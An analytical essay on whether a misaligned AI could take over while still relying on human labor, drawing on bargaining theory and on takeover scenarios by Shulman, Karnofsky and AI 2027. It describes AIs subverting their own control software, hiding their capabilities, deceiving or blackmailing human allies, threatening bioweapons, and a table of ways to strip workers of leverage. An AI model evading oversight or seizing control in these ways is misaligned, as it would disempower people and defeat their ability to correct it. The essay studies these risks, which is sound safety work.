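# Could a misaligned AI take over while still depending on human workers?

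## The argument from dependence and the reply to it

The argument from dependence holds that the danger of an AI takeover is still some way off. AI systems need chips, electricity and buildings, all of which people make and maintain. If an AI turned against the people who keep it running, they could stop work, and the AI would soon stop too. People who accept this argument think humanity is fairly safe until machines can do the jobs of technicians, miners and power-line crews.

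Critics reply that an AI could depend on people and still have little to fear from them, provided they kept working. Kings, for example, depended on farmers for thousands of years, and the farmers mostly did not govern. People might keep working for an AI because it paid them well, because they did not know whom they were working for, or because it controlled the governments and firms that gave them their instructions.

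### Misalignment, takeover and the point of no return

A misaligned AI is an AI system, or many acting together, that pursues goals its developers and the public did not intend and would reject. Developers train modern systems rather than writing in their goals line by line, and what a system learns to pursue can differ from what they had in mind. Having goals in this sense does not require feelings or consciousness. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni (2026) assumes only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals and that these can differ from the intended ones, and he cites experiments in which researchers observed both. An AI that commits fraud as its criminal developer intended is dangerous but not misaligned in this sense.

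A takeover happens when an AI gains control over society's main decisions and people can no longer reverse this, even if nobody dies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than they are) without better alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it". He treats deaths as a possible consequence, saying that in that case "most people could die", as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes several senses in which a takeover could disempower humanity. He concludes that the most radical ones require an extremely powerful AI, and he thinks the case for expecting one is so far only speculative.

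The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent or undo a takeover. It could come well before anyone sees an AI giving orders, and nothing need look wrong at the time. Similarly, a chess player can have a lost position ten moves before checkmate, and a weak player may not notice until just before the end.

The difference between dependence and leverage is central to the dispute. An AI is dependent on people if it would lose much of what it wants without the labor, chips, power or upkeep they supply. People have leverage over an AI if they can get it to stop or make a concession by credibly threatening to withhold something it needs.

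### What AI still needs people for

There is little doubt that AI systems depend on people in late 2026. In December, Craig Hale reported that half of the technician jobs at American data centers stay advertised for more than a month (*US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies*, 2026). In September, Preston Fore described how investment in AI is driving a surge in well-paid manual work (*Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs*, 2026).

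Behind the data centers stand the electricity grid and the factories that make chips. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that GPUs, the chips on which most large AI systems run, last about five to seven years and then need replacing. Only a few companies can carry out each step of making them, and much of the know-how sits in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. Robots are not yet a substitute. Factories turn out humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands, according to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, but she describes them as not very useful for now. She was speaking in a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, which Cotra and Lee published as *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

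### The argument from dependence

From these facts the argument runs as follows.

1. A misaligned AI needs human labor to keep running, and will need it until machines can do the same work.
2. People can withhold their labor.
3. A takeover that people can halt has not succeeded.
4. So people keep their leverage, and no takeover succeeds, until machines replace the workers.

Lee made the best-known argument from dependence in May 2023, in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, an Understanding AI article with a section headed "AI needs us more than we need it". He wrote that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any superintelligent AI connected to it. He argued that robots could not replace these workers because there were too few of them, they lacked the dexterity to mend a fiber-optic cable or swap a failed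 server, and they needed people to repair them.

Lee also used the atomic bomb as a historical example. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard saw that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb, but he could not build one on his own. It took a government project with tens of thousands of employees and billions of dollars, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use the bombs. Lee concluded that an AI takeover, if one came at all, would take decades and leave people plenty of time to change course. He advised keeping people in charge of the physical world, for example by taking the computers that run power plants off the internet and being slow to hand weapons and vehicles over to machines.

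AI Impacts puts the point more starkly: "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI). The obvious objection is that a very capable AI could work out how to run the grid and the chip factories itself. AI Impacts answers that the AI could not be sure of this without trying, and that people would notice it practicing semiconductor manufacturing much more easily than they would notice it lying about its motives. This argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals. An AI without them might not care whether it survived, but it would also have less reason to seek power. One reader complained that the piece does not consider how an AI would try to solve these problems, and so misses obvious ways around some of them. That seems fair, though the reader did not name any.

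In 2025, a team at RAND, an American policy research institute, reached a similar view after studying whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team found that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but not impossible. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, so an AI would have to keep working against the survivors while society fell apart around it. Vermeer lists four requirements for such an AI. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to "carry on without humans around to support it". The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were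 missing.

The RAND team counted only the death of every human being as extinction and set aside anything less, including the collapse of society. Its findings are therefore of little use in judging whether an AI could rule over people who were still alive.

The same gap runs through the whole case for dependence, because "dependence" covers two different claims. The first is that an AI that kills its suppliers kills itself. This holds whatever the suppliers know or want, since dead technicians can't repair anything. The second is that living suppliers can stop an AI by refusing to work, which holds only if they are in a position to refuse. AI Impacts and RAND mostly support the first claim. Concluding that people stay in control requires a further step, which the numbered argument above covers in one sentence, "People can withhold their labor."

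### Self-sufficient AI

In a January 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined what it would mean for AIs to no longer need humans. She describes a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that support them, such that if every human suddenly died, the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely".

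This standard is demanding because the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings to hold the chips and power stations to run them. When one source of energy or raw material ran short, they would have to find another. Being able to do all this would not be enough by itself. If humans were still maintaining the power plants when everyone died, even a very able AI might not get robots into place before the power failed. Cotra does not expect a long delay between AIs being able to do this work and actually doing it. She thinks AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own operations, with obstacles such as regulation adding no more than a couple of years.

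Cotra believes that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. In their debate, Lee put the chance of this happening within twenty years below 10 percent. His median guess was fifty years, and he allowed a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee has watched delivery robots and driverless cars take years longer to spread than their early performance suggested, while Cotra thinks humanoid robots mainly need better brains, which AI progress may supply.

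The date of self-sufficiency matters a great deal for extinction because, as Cotra says, AIs that killed the last human before then would be taking themselves down too. But control does not require self-sufficiency, because a ruler can depend on workers as long as they keep working. Cotra wrote that AIs might plausibly seize power and keep "robust control" of the world while they still needed people for important physical work. She added that an AI might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it lacked, perhaps in secret. For these reasons, she thinks it would be a mistake to delay safety measures until a self-sufficient AI population plainly exists.

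Some recent academic work focuses on the later danger. Mohseni identifies two sources of human leverage over AI, its dependence on what humans supply and the harm people could do to it, and expects both to shrink as AI grows more capable. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model in which AI systems do better by staying aligned, because after a failure people prefer to restore the aligned ones. This incentive weakens once AI systems can restore themselves. In both accounts, the danger begins when AI depends less on humans. Cotra's remark raises the possibility that humans could lose their leverage while AI still depends on them.

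### The reply

Set out in the same way, the reply to the argument from dependence is this.

1. People who supply something an AI needs have leverage only if they can credibly threaten to withhold it.
2. They can do so only if they know whom their work serves, want to stop, are able to stop together, are hard to replace in time and can bear the cost of stopping.
3. Pay, deception or control of institutions could defeat at least one of these conditions while the AI still needed the work.
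4. So an AI could pass the point of no return, and complete a takeover, while it still depended on human workers.

A critic can accept nearly everything in the original argument, including that the AI needs human labor and that a takeover people can halt has not succeeded. But the critic rejects the step from "the AI needs us" to "we are able to withhold what it needs". This step is easy to miss, perhaps because "they need us" already sounds like a threat in ordinary speech. Lee's story about the bomb shows the difference. Szilard and Truman both needed the same tens of thousands of workers, but neither Szilard nor the workers got to decide.

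Even people who expect the worst from AI accept that it would start out dependent on humans. According to a review in The Spectator, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first and might have to manipulate them. An essay in Live Science describes a hypothetical AI that avoids open conflict, which might do some damage, and instead convinces people that building it more power plants and chips is their own idea.

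Lee argued in his 2023 article that an AI would need co-conspirators willing to help for months or years while keeping the secret from friends and family. He could not see how a machine with no body and no friends would inspire such loyalty. A reader of Understanding AI objected that the AI might not need loyalty. Workers in an Amazon warehouse already take items off shelves and pack them as a computer directs, and they would not know if a rogue AI were giving the directions. An AI, the reader wrote, need only "subvert the systems that millions of humans already trust and take direction from".

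Another reader suggested that an AI could simply earn money and hire people. Lee replied with a thought experiment in which an AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and tries to build an army. Lee predicted that local officials would want to meet the chief executive before they permitted a large factory. The staff would work out that they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government, which would shut the factory down.

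This is a good answer to a plan that requires an army. It has much less force against an AI that wants people to carry on with their existing jobs, because replacing failed servers looks the same to a technician whoever is in charge. By 2026 Lee had conceded part of the point. Cotra asked him about people wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI told them what to do. He agreed that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way, making all the high-level decisions, a decade or more before robots could take over the work. But he hoped people would not "put up with that". His objection therefore depended on people refusing, which the critic says nobody can take for granted.

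### Possible and likely

The reply is a claim about what is possible, so one coherent way of keeping people at work past the point of no return would be enough to establish it. Judging how likely any such way is to succeed would take further evidence about how well AI systems can persuade and conceal, and about what people do once they grow suspicious.

A weaker argument from dependence can survive the reply. An AI that needs the cooperation of many people may find a takeover slower, harder and riskier than one that needs nobody, even if a takeover remains possible. AI Impacts takes roughly this position on the suggestion that an AI might enslave or persuade everyone with the relevant skills. They write that an AI could do this, but that winning over all those people, spread across the world, seems significantly harder than winning over a small group it chose.

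The 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's AI systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Doing without human workers is not on this list, though the list is short and was written by a journalist.

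## When being needed gives people leverage

Sociologists and economists have long studied the difference between being needed and having leverage. The sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) starts from the claim that B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. This seems to support Lee, because it implies that the technicians who keep an AI running should have a great deal of power over it.

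Emerson defines A's dependence on B as growing with how much A wants something B can provide, and shrinking with how easily A could get it elsewhere. He gives the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. They take turns, and neither dominates. Then a third child moves into the neighborhood and befriends A but not B. A likes playing as much as before, and B is as good a playmate as ever, but Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B because A now has someone else to play with.

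In the same way, an AI might need technicians as much as it needs electricity but have little need for any particular technician. Saying that AI depends on people treats them as a single supplier. Emerson counted a group as one party only if its members act together. He saw forming such a group as one of the main ways weaker parties can restore the balance, because it takes away the stronger party's alternatives. He read Marx's call to the workers of the world as an appeal to do this.

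Emerson also stressed that people may have power without using it. Years of uninterrupted work are therefore weak evidence that the workers couldn't have stopped. He described a process he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its values so that giving in hurts less. This doesn't change the balance of power, but people who have gone through it may no longer want to use whatever power they have.

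### Threats and the disagreement point

Emerson's theory explains where power comes from but gives no way to calculate what a party gets by using it. Bargaining theory, which began with the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), provides one. Nash considered two people who could both gain from a deal. The disagreement point is what each of them ends up with if they fail to agree. Nash showed that only one deal meets a few plausible requirements, such as wasting nothing and treating equally placed people equally. That deal maximizes the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point.

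Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it, and each cares only about the money. If neither gets anything without a deal, they take $50 each. If one of them would get $40 without a deal, that person gets $70, which is the $40 plus half of the remaining $60.

A second paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), extended the theory to cases in which the two sides can threaten each other. Suppose the better-placed person can credibly threaten to cost the other $20 if the talks fail, at no expense to himself. The division moves from $70 and $30 to $80 and $20, although nobody carries out the threat. Each person's share therefore depends partly on how badly the other could hurt them if they don't reach a deal.

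Nash assumed that both sides were highly rational, equally good at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences. These are strong assumptions even for two people haggling over a house, and stronger still when one side is a technician who may not know that the other is an AI.

### The five conditions

A threat to stop work gives people leverage over an AI only if they would carry it out, the stoppage would do real damage, and they could keep it up until the AI gave way. They won't carry out the threat unless they know whom their work serves and want to stop. The stoppage will do little damage unless they can stop together and are hard to replace in time. They can't keep it up unless they can endure the consequences of stopping.

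Many people have had little say even though others badly needed their labor. The German sociologist Max Weber used the example of slavery in *Economy and Society* (English edition 1968). Some members of the workers' movement in his day believed that workers were bound to hold political power because industry could not do without them. Weber answered that slaves were just as indispensable in any economy that ran on slave labor, so by this reasoning they would have held political power too.

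Slaves on a plantation met three of the five conditions. They knew whom their work served, most of them almost certainly wanted to stop, and the planters could not have replaced them all within a season. But they had little leverage because they lacked the other two. Owners and patrols made it hard to organize across plantations, and anyone who refused to work risked a whipping, sale away from their family, or death.

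In the South African gold mines, workers who were needed but easy to replace had little power to raise their wages. Wilson (1972), in *Labour in the South African Gold Mines 1911–1969*, describes how the mining companies colluded to hold down the wages of Black miners, which in real terms were no higher at the end of the period than in 1911. The companies recruited these miners from across southern Africa through a central organization, so a miner who quit could expect to be replaced. White miners had a strong bargaining position, and Wilson found that they took the gains from rising productivity. The mines needed both groups to run. Race and law separated the two groups in many ways besides replaceability, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause, but it does show that pay didn't simply depend on whether the mines needed the workers.

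Weber also describes people who are needed but do not want to stop working. An army that occupies a country needs that country's officials, but he observed that it only has to replace those at the top. The rest carry on because everyone, especially the enemy, has an interest in a working administration. Similarly, Bismarck spent years making his ministers depend on him, and was surprised when they kept running their offices as usual after he resigned.

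To stop a takeover, workers would also have to know that one was under way. Most of the people who built the first atomic bombs did not know what they were building, so they could not have refused to build a bomb, though they could have gone on strike for better pay. Similarly, workers who don't know that an AI is behind their orders can still win concessions over wages and hours, because for that they only need to know who pays them.

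In other cases, being needed did bring power. Weber thought that trained officials usually have a great deal of power because the ruler is an amateur facing experts. When Frederick the Great issued decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them. But Weber adds two qualifications that closely match the conditions. A monarch with plenty of ambitious candidates can easily replace an awkward official, and only officials with their own money can afford to risk their posts. In an AI takeover, workers would also lack much of the officials' advantage in expertise, since the AI would probably know more about the work than most of them.

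The conditions are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. An engineer whom nobody can replace does not need a union, but a million easily replaced warehouse workers need one that includes most of the people who might take their jobs.

### Mohseni's model

Mohseni models dependence and bargaining together. People get a share x of one unit of resources, and the AI gets the rest. In the full model, the AI can care about people to some degree, but here we set that to zero, so it gives people resources only in exchange for what they supply. Four quantities matter most.

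- The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human support. At θ = 0 it produces nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it has no use for them.
- The share that sustains human labor, x̄, is the least that people must get for their work, institutions and infrastructure to keep going. Below it, the AI's productivity falls to the fraction θ.
- The share that leaves people as well off as before AI, x_h, is less than the whole, because AI makes each unit of resources more productive in human hands.
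- The human disagreement point is what people would have if they and the AI stopped cooperating. Mohseni sets it at their payoff before AI, less a fraction δ that they would lose in the conflict. The loss need not come from a war. An AI that outbid people for land and energy would have the same effect.

Much of the paper's argument depends on the difference between life before AI and the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if there is no deal. People who say that humans and AI will both benefit from cooperation are comparing the future with life before AI. But a bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which may be much worse. A deal can therefore be peaceful and acceptable to everyone and still leave people poorer than if they had never built the AI.

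Proposition 1 gives the condition for a deal that benefits both sides to exist. If people get a share x and keep working, the AI produces in proportion to 1 − x. If it does without them and keeps everything, it produces in proportion to θ. So the AI gains from giving people a share only if x is less than 1 − θ. People do better than they did before AI only if x is greater than x_h. A deal can therefore benefit both sides only if x_h is less than 1 − θ. The share that sustains people's labor, x̄, must also be less than 1 − θ, or the AI would not gain from keeping them working.

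The AI's capability does not appear in this condition because it multiplies what the AI can make with people and what it can make without them by the same factor. A much more capable AI would therefore be just as willing to pay people, as long as it was no more independent of them. Mohseni thinks a more capable AI would also be more independent, but that is a separate assumption.

The second part of Proposition 1 adds the damage people could do to the AI if bargaining failed. This damage, γ, is measured as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity. An AI that cares nothing for people will then leave them better off than before AI only if x_h is less than 1 − θ + γ. Threatening such damage is leverage in a wider sense than withholding labor, and it is the only kind left once the AI is fully independent. In that case, people who needed a quarter of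 the resources would have to be able to threaten the loss of more than a quarter of the AI's potential output.

### A deal with an AI that needs people completely

In Proposition 1, Mohseni claims only that a good deal is available. Proposition 2 concerns the deal the AI makes when it has nearly all the bargaining power, which here means advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to an offer. Such an AI offers people the least it can while still getting them to accept and keep working. Their payoff is then close to the higher of their disagreement payoff and what they get from the share x̄.

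Mohseni measures the human payoff as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how productive those resources are in their hands. Before AI, people have all the resources and s is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Suppose AI raises s to 4. People can now reach the same payoff with a quarter of the resources, since 4 × 1/4 = 1. Suppose also that a share of 0.1 is enough to keep them working, that conflict would take away half their former payoff, and that the AI depends on them totally.

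The AI could give people a quarter of the resources and keep three-quarters of its maximum output, which would be far better for it than producing nothing. But people would also keep working for a tenth of the resources, because that gives them a payoff of 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 0.33, compared with about 0.32 if they refuse. So they accept and end up with roughly half of what they had before AI, although the AI could produce nothing without them.

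If people lost nothing in a conflict, they could fall back on their old payoff of 0.63, and the AI would have to match it by giving them a quarter of the resources. If they lost 80 percent of their old payoff rather than half, they would still get about 0.33, because they could not do the work with less than a tenth of the resources. Total dependence protects people here, but only enough to keep them able to work, which is as much protection as plantation slaves had.

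Bargaining power makes the biggest difference. If the two sides had equal bargaining power and the original example were otherwise unchanged, people would get about 40 percent of the resources and a payoff of about 0.80, well above what they had before AI. The bleak result therefore depends on assuming that the AI can make something close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Mohseni assumes that bargaining power grows with capability and does not derive this from anything more basic.

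Mohseni also solved the model at 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A mutually beneficial deal with an AI that cared nothing for people was available at 62 percent of them, but the two sides reached one at only 37 percent. People came out ahead in more than 99 percent of the combinations where the AI's independence, its bargaining power and people's losses from conflict were all low. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and don't measure how likely each outcome is. In a separate illustration, Mohseni raised capability, independence, bargaining power and losses from conflict together. People fell below their old payoff when the AI's independence reached only about 0.34, at which point it would still lose about two-thirds of its productivity without them.

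### One supplier or many

In the worked example, people bargain as a single group, but Proposition 8 covers the case where groups compete. Suppose two or more identical groups could each supply something the AI needs, and the AI buys from whichever asks for the least. If the chosen group were getting more than its disagreement payoff, another group could do better than its own disagreement payoff by asking for slightly less and winning the work. No group has reason to ask for less than its disagreement payoff, so every group ends up with exactly that, however much the AI needs the input.

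How much the AI needs an input therefore doesn't affect the price. The AI might stop working within hours without technicians, but they would still have no leverage if several teams, each able to do the work alone, were competing for the job. This matches Emerson's example once the third child arrives. Mohseni concludes that leverage requires a chokepoint, which is an input the AI needs and can get only from one supplier or one united group.

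The proposition makes the demanding assumption that any one of the groups could meet the AI's whole need. If an AI needed four-fifths of the world's chip engineers, the remaining fifth could not replace the rest, so each large group would keep some leverage. Data centers struggle to fill technician jobs, so there does not appear to be a surplus of technicians at present who could replace those already working. This shortage gives technicians some bargaining power even without a union, though an AI with enough time could train more technicians.

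A chokepoint also gives leverage only to whoever controls it. Mohseni computes an example in which 5 percent of people control what the AI depends on. This elite stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92, even if the AI cares nothing for anyone. By the time its independence is 0.5, everyone else needs the AI to care about them a good deal to stay better off. The gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If the two groups are equal in both respects, the gap at 0.5 disappears. Still, a few companies control the chip supply, and their owners could plausibly make a deal that was excellent for them and terrible for everyone else.

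### How much the model can bear

Most of the model treats humanity as a single party, which favors the argument from dependence. People in the worked example are perfectly united, as the third of the five conditions requires, but they still do badly because a breakdown would hurt them and they cannot hold out for more. They would do no better if they were divided.

A more realistic account would let groups of people form and dissolve. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray 2025) extends Nash's theory to cases in which coalitions as well as individuals have something to fall back on. In its solution, a coalition's alternative constrains the bargain but does not change the individual disagreement payoffs from which Nash measures each person's gain. This suggests that the option of walking out together would help technicians only if they could get more that way than the AI was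 offering, in which case the AI would have to raise its offer to that level. So a united coalition can restore the leverage that critics of Mohseni would hope for, but only if its members would be reasonably well off during the walkout.

In most of the model, the AI side of the bargain is also a single party. Mohseni shows that if several AIs with conflicting goals competed to work with people, the human share could rise as far as 1 − θ, which is everything when the AIs depend totally on people. This may be the paper's best reason for optimism. Collusion among the South African mining companies mattered so much for the same reason, since miners would have done better if the companies had bid against one another. But Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, might bargain as one. That seems right for copies but is less clear for AIs from rival companies, unless they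 manage to cooperate against people.

Another assumption is that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. This seems likely if robots improve, but Mohseni allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing, so AI might never stop depending on them. The claim that human leverage eventually disappears depends on this assumption, but Propositions 2 and 8 do not. They show that people can be badly off even at θ = 0, and they are the results that bear on a takeover by an AI that still needs workers.

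A larger limitation is that the model measures how well off people are, while a takeover is about who makes the decisions. An AI could pay its workers generously and still control everything that mattered. Mohseni extends the model to people who value both what they consume and being able to correct the AI. If nothing could compensate them for losing that ability, an AI that has nearly all the bargaining power and doesn't care about people leaves them worse off than before. But the AI in this extension no longer needs human labor, so Mohseni never models the case in dispute, where an AI needs workers and keeps control over them anyway. The step from low pay to lost control is an inference, though a natural one, because in both cases people would have to threaten to stop working to get their way.

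In the model, people might use their leverage before losing it by halting the transition if they foresee that a more capable AI would offer them a worse deal. To do so, they must know how capable the AI has become. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and an AI loses little enough by hiding its capability, then every highly capable AI has reason to hide it, including the aligned ones. This result also requires highly capable AIs to be fairly rare, since otherwise people would stop trusting AIs that seemed weak. The first of the five conditions can therefore fail without anybody telling an elaborate lie.

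### Why dependence does not secure good treatment

The AI in a bargaining model acts as if it has calculated what it can get away with. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao reach a related conclusion without assuming that AI systems plan anything. They ask which kinds of behavior would spread among AI systems that compete for computing resources, much as traits spread through natural selection. Related systems, such as the members of one model family, form a lineage. Each system can spend some of its resources on helping people or all of them on making more copies. Occasionally a failure hits the whole lineage, and people may restore it.

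Suppose people repair every AI system that breaks, regardless of how it has behaved. Helping people then uses some of an AI lineage's resources and earns it nothing that its rivals don't also get, so unhelpful lineages spread, even if none of them could survive without human repairs. Helpful lineages gain no advantage even if they make the human population larger or more capable, and so better able to support AI, because every lineage shares that benefit.

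Selection can favor helping people if people restore helpful systems in preference to others, but they may have to distinguish between the two quite accurately. Suppose that AI systems cannot restore themselves, that failures occur in 2 percent of training and deployment cycles, that helping uses 10 percent of a system's resources, and that people offer no reward except restoration. The paper's formula implies that people must restore a helpful system at least 86 percent of the time, and an unhelpful one at most 14 percent of the time, before selection favors any help. Even with perfect accuracy, only a fifth of AI activity would go to helping people. More generous rewards could raise that share to 100 percent if people directed them to helpful systems accurately enough.

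If a technician repairs every server that fails, regardless of who uses it or how the AI running on it behaves, the AI's complete dependence on that technician gives it no reason to treat anyone well. To gain leverage, people would have to know which systems were harming them and be willing to leave those systems broken. Finding out takes effort, and others share the benefit, so people may leave the job to someone else.

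Dependence still gives people some protection in this model. If AI cannot restore itself, a shrinking human population makes fewer repairs, which weakens the AI and limits the harm it can do. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, AI then cannot drive the human population to zero. AI Impacts described the same protection against extinction, but people could still be treated badly for as long as they keep making repairs.

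### How an AI could remove leverage

An AI could pick whichever of the five conditions was easiest to undermine in each workplace.

| Method | Condition it mainly attacks | Other conditions it can weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Wanting to stop | Stopping together, if contracts split the group; bearing the cost, once people rely on the wages |
| Deception | Knowing whom the work serves | Wanting to stop, if the work seems harmless; stopping together, if people cannot agree on what is happening |
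| Control of institutions | Stopping together, through rules against strikes and organizing | Being hard to replace, if governments and firms train substitutes; wanting to stop, if the orders seem legitimate |
| Punishment | Bearing the cost of stopping | Stopping together, if people are afraid to organize |

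## Takeover scenarios in which people keep working

Several writers have described AI takeovers in detail, and in most of their scenarios people keep working for the AI for months or years. To understand how each scenario deals with the AI's dependence on people, we can ask what they supply, why they keep supplying it, what they believe is happening, and when the AI stops needing them.

### Hidden AIs

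The researcher Carl Shulman described two kinds of takeover in a 2023 interview, which Dwarkesh Patel published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Both start with many AI systems that can act together and would all take over if they could.

In the first kind of scenario, the AIs begin by hacking the servers they run on. Everything developers use to control an AI is software on those servers, including the training process that corrects its behavior and any tools for detecting lies. By then AIs would probably be writing much of this software, so they could leave weaknesses in it for themselves. Once the controls stop working, the AIs can send developers whatever results they like, an outcome Shulman compares to a Potemkin village.

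For some time afterward, nothing seems to change. People supply chips, electricity, factories and robots, as they had already planned, because they want cures for diseases and each major power fears that a rival will build a robot army first. They believe they have solved alignment until their largely automated military disobeys an order. Deciding against a robot army might not save them, because AIs would also be running the factories.

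Shulman thinks people could lose to the AIs quite early in this scenario, when they lose control of the software. But he adds that people could still destroy the servers until the AIs had machinery that could survive without people, or "until they have control of human society". An AI that controlled society might therefore be safe from such an attack while it still needed human workers.

For much of the story, people could stop the takeover by cutting the power, but they don't because they don't know they should. Only the first of the five conditions for leverage has clearly failed. Whether people have already passed the point of no return depends on whether anyone would have found out in time.

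### AIs that bargain

AIs might act sooner if they expected newer models to replace them or thought someone might discover them while they waited. In Shulman's second kind of takeover, they reveal themselves while they still need people for most physical work. They then have to stop people from bombing the data centers. Shulman suggests they could threaten to use a biological weapon capable of killing most of humanity, because it needs much less equipment than a nuclear one. The AIs demand only that people leave them alone while they build robots that can survive without human help, and they promise to treat people well.

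Patel objected that governments would rather lose most of their people than lose power to an AI forever. Shulman replied that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and the hope of catching up later, and that they would not know whether the promises were false.

Shulman also imagines the AIs approaching countries that are behind in AI, such as North Korea or Russia, and trading advanced technology for infrastructure and for workers to build robots and data centers. If one government refused, another might accept. He compares this to the conquest of Mexico, in which local allies made up most of the Spanish side. Patel can't believe that any government would be stupid enough to take such a deal, but Shulman expects the AIs to have plenty of arguments for it.

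People in this scenario know that they are dealing with an AI, but they cannot coordinate to stop. The governments resemble the competing suppliers in Mohseni's model. The weapon also worsens their disagreement point, since refusing could now kill them. Shulman does not think any one of these methods would be sure to work. For example, he expects people to resist propaganda and treats it as one tool among many.

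### Shulman on supply chains

Patel asked whether AIs that relied on complex global supply chains would be easy to disrupt. Shulman answered that this reliance would help only a little against AIs that stayed hidden, because the supply chains would be building everything the AIs needed. AIs that revealed themselves early would face more constraints, since large data centers are easy to find and attack. He thought the main benefit of such a centralized supply chain was the chance it gives governments to regulate AI before any of this begins.

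The best short answer to the argument that an AI could not take over while it needs people is probably that needing them gives it a strong reason to hide, since it is in most danger when they know what it is doing. People who expect a takeover to start with open conflict would be watching for the wrong sign.

But hiding might be very hard. Developers constantly test and retrain AI systems, and they reward whatever looks best to human judges. They could reward an AI for producing a good plan to suppress an AI revolt, or evidence that one is under way. Shulman says that no human conspiracy has ever faced such pressure. He put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at about one in four or one in five. Dependence on human workers may therefore protect people indirectly, by pushing AIs toward a strategy that is hard to carry out.

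### Human allies

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had made a related argument in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if they all tried to. He estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. But the copies would have no bodies, and people could shut most of them down by attacking the few sites that housed their servers.

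The AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", where they could safely run servers and factories. Some people would help them get one because the AIs had deceived or blackmailed them, and others because the AIs had sincerely promised to treat them better once in charge. The AIs would give these allies inventions and instructions for making money. The allies would then rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities would find it hard to tell that anything was wrong. Other people might build robots without knowing that the AIs could take control of them.

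This weakens Lee's objection that an AI could not inspire enough loyalty in its co-conspirators. The AI would need few of them, and most of what they did would look like ordinary business. But the headquarters would still depend on people who had never heard of it for electricity and replacement chips. Karnofsky largely assumes these people would keep working. That is reasonable while they don't know about the headquarters, but they might find out about it once it was large enough to threaten the world. Karnofsky answers that by then it could have enough weapons and allies to make people hesitate to attack it, as many small countries do today.

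### Workers in special economic zones

The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its most capable AI is working against it. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using the AI, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In the "race" ending that follows, the AI designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it rather than to people.

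In AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI called Agent-5 is soon advising much of the American government. They write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Nobody has built the robot factories by then. Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people could probably still shut it down, and it relies on them not wanting to.

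In 2028 the American and Chinese governments create special economic zones, where they waive regulations and let AI plan production. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for enormous salaries and a share in the companies. Through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, Agent-5 tells them exactly how to build factories generations ahead of existing ones. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. By late 2029 people realize that they are obsolete, and many who still go to work only pretend to do their jobs. In mid-2030 the AI that has replaced Agent-5 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its expansion.

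The arrangement in the zones resembles the one with cameras and earpieces that Lee hoped people would not accept. In *AI 2027*, people accept it eagerly because the pay is excellent. They know that an AI is giving the instructions and are wrong only about its goals. Lee also expected the government to shut down a factory making killer robots, but people could not count on that if the government itself wanted the factory.

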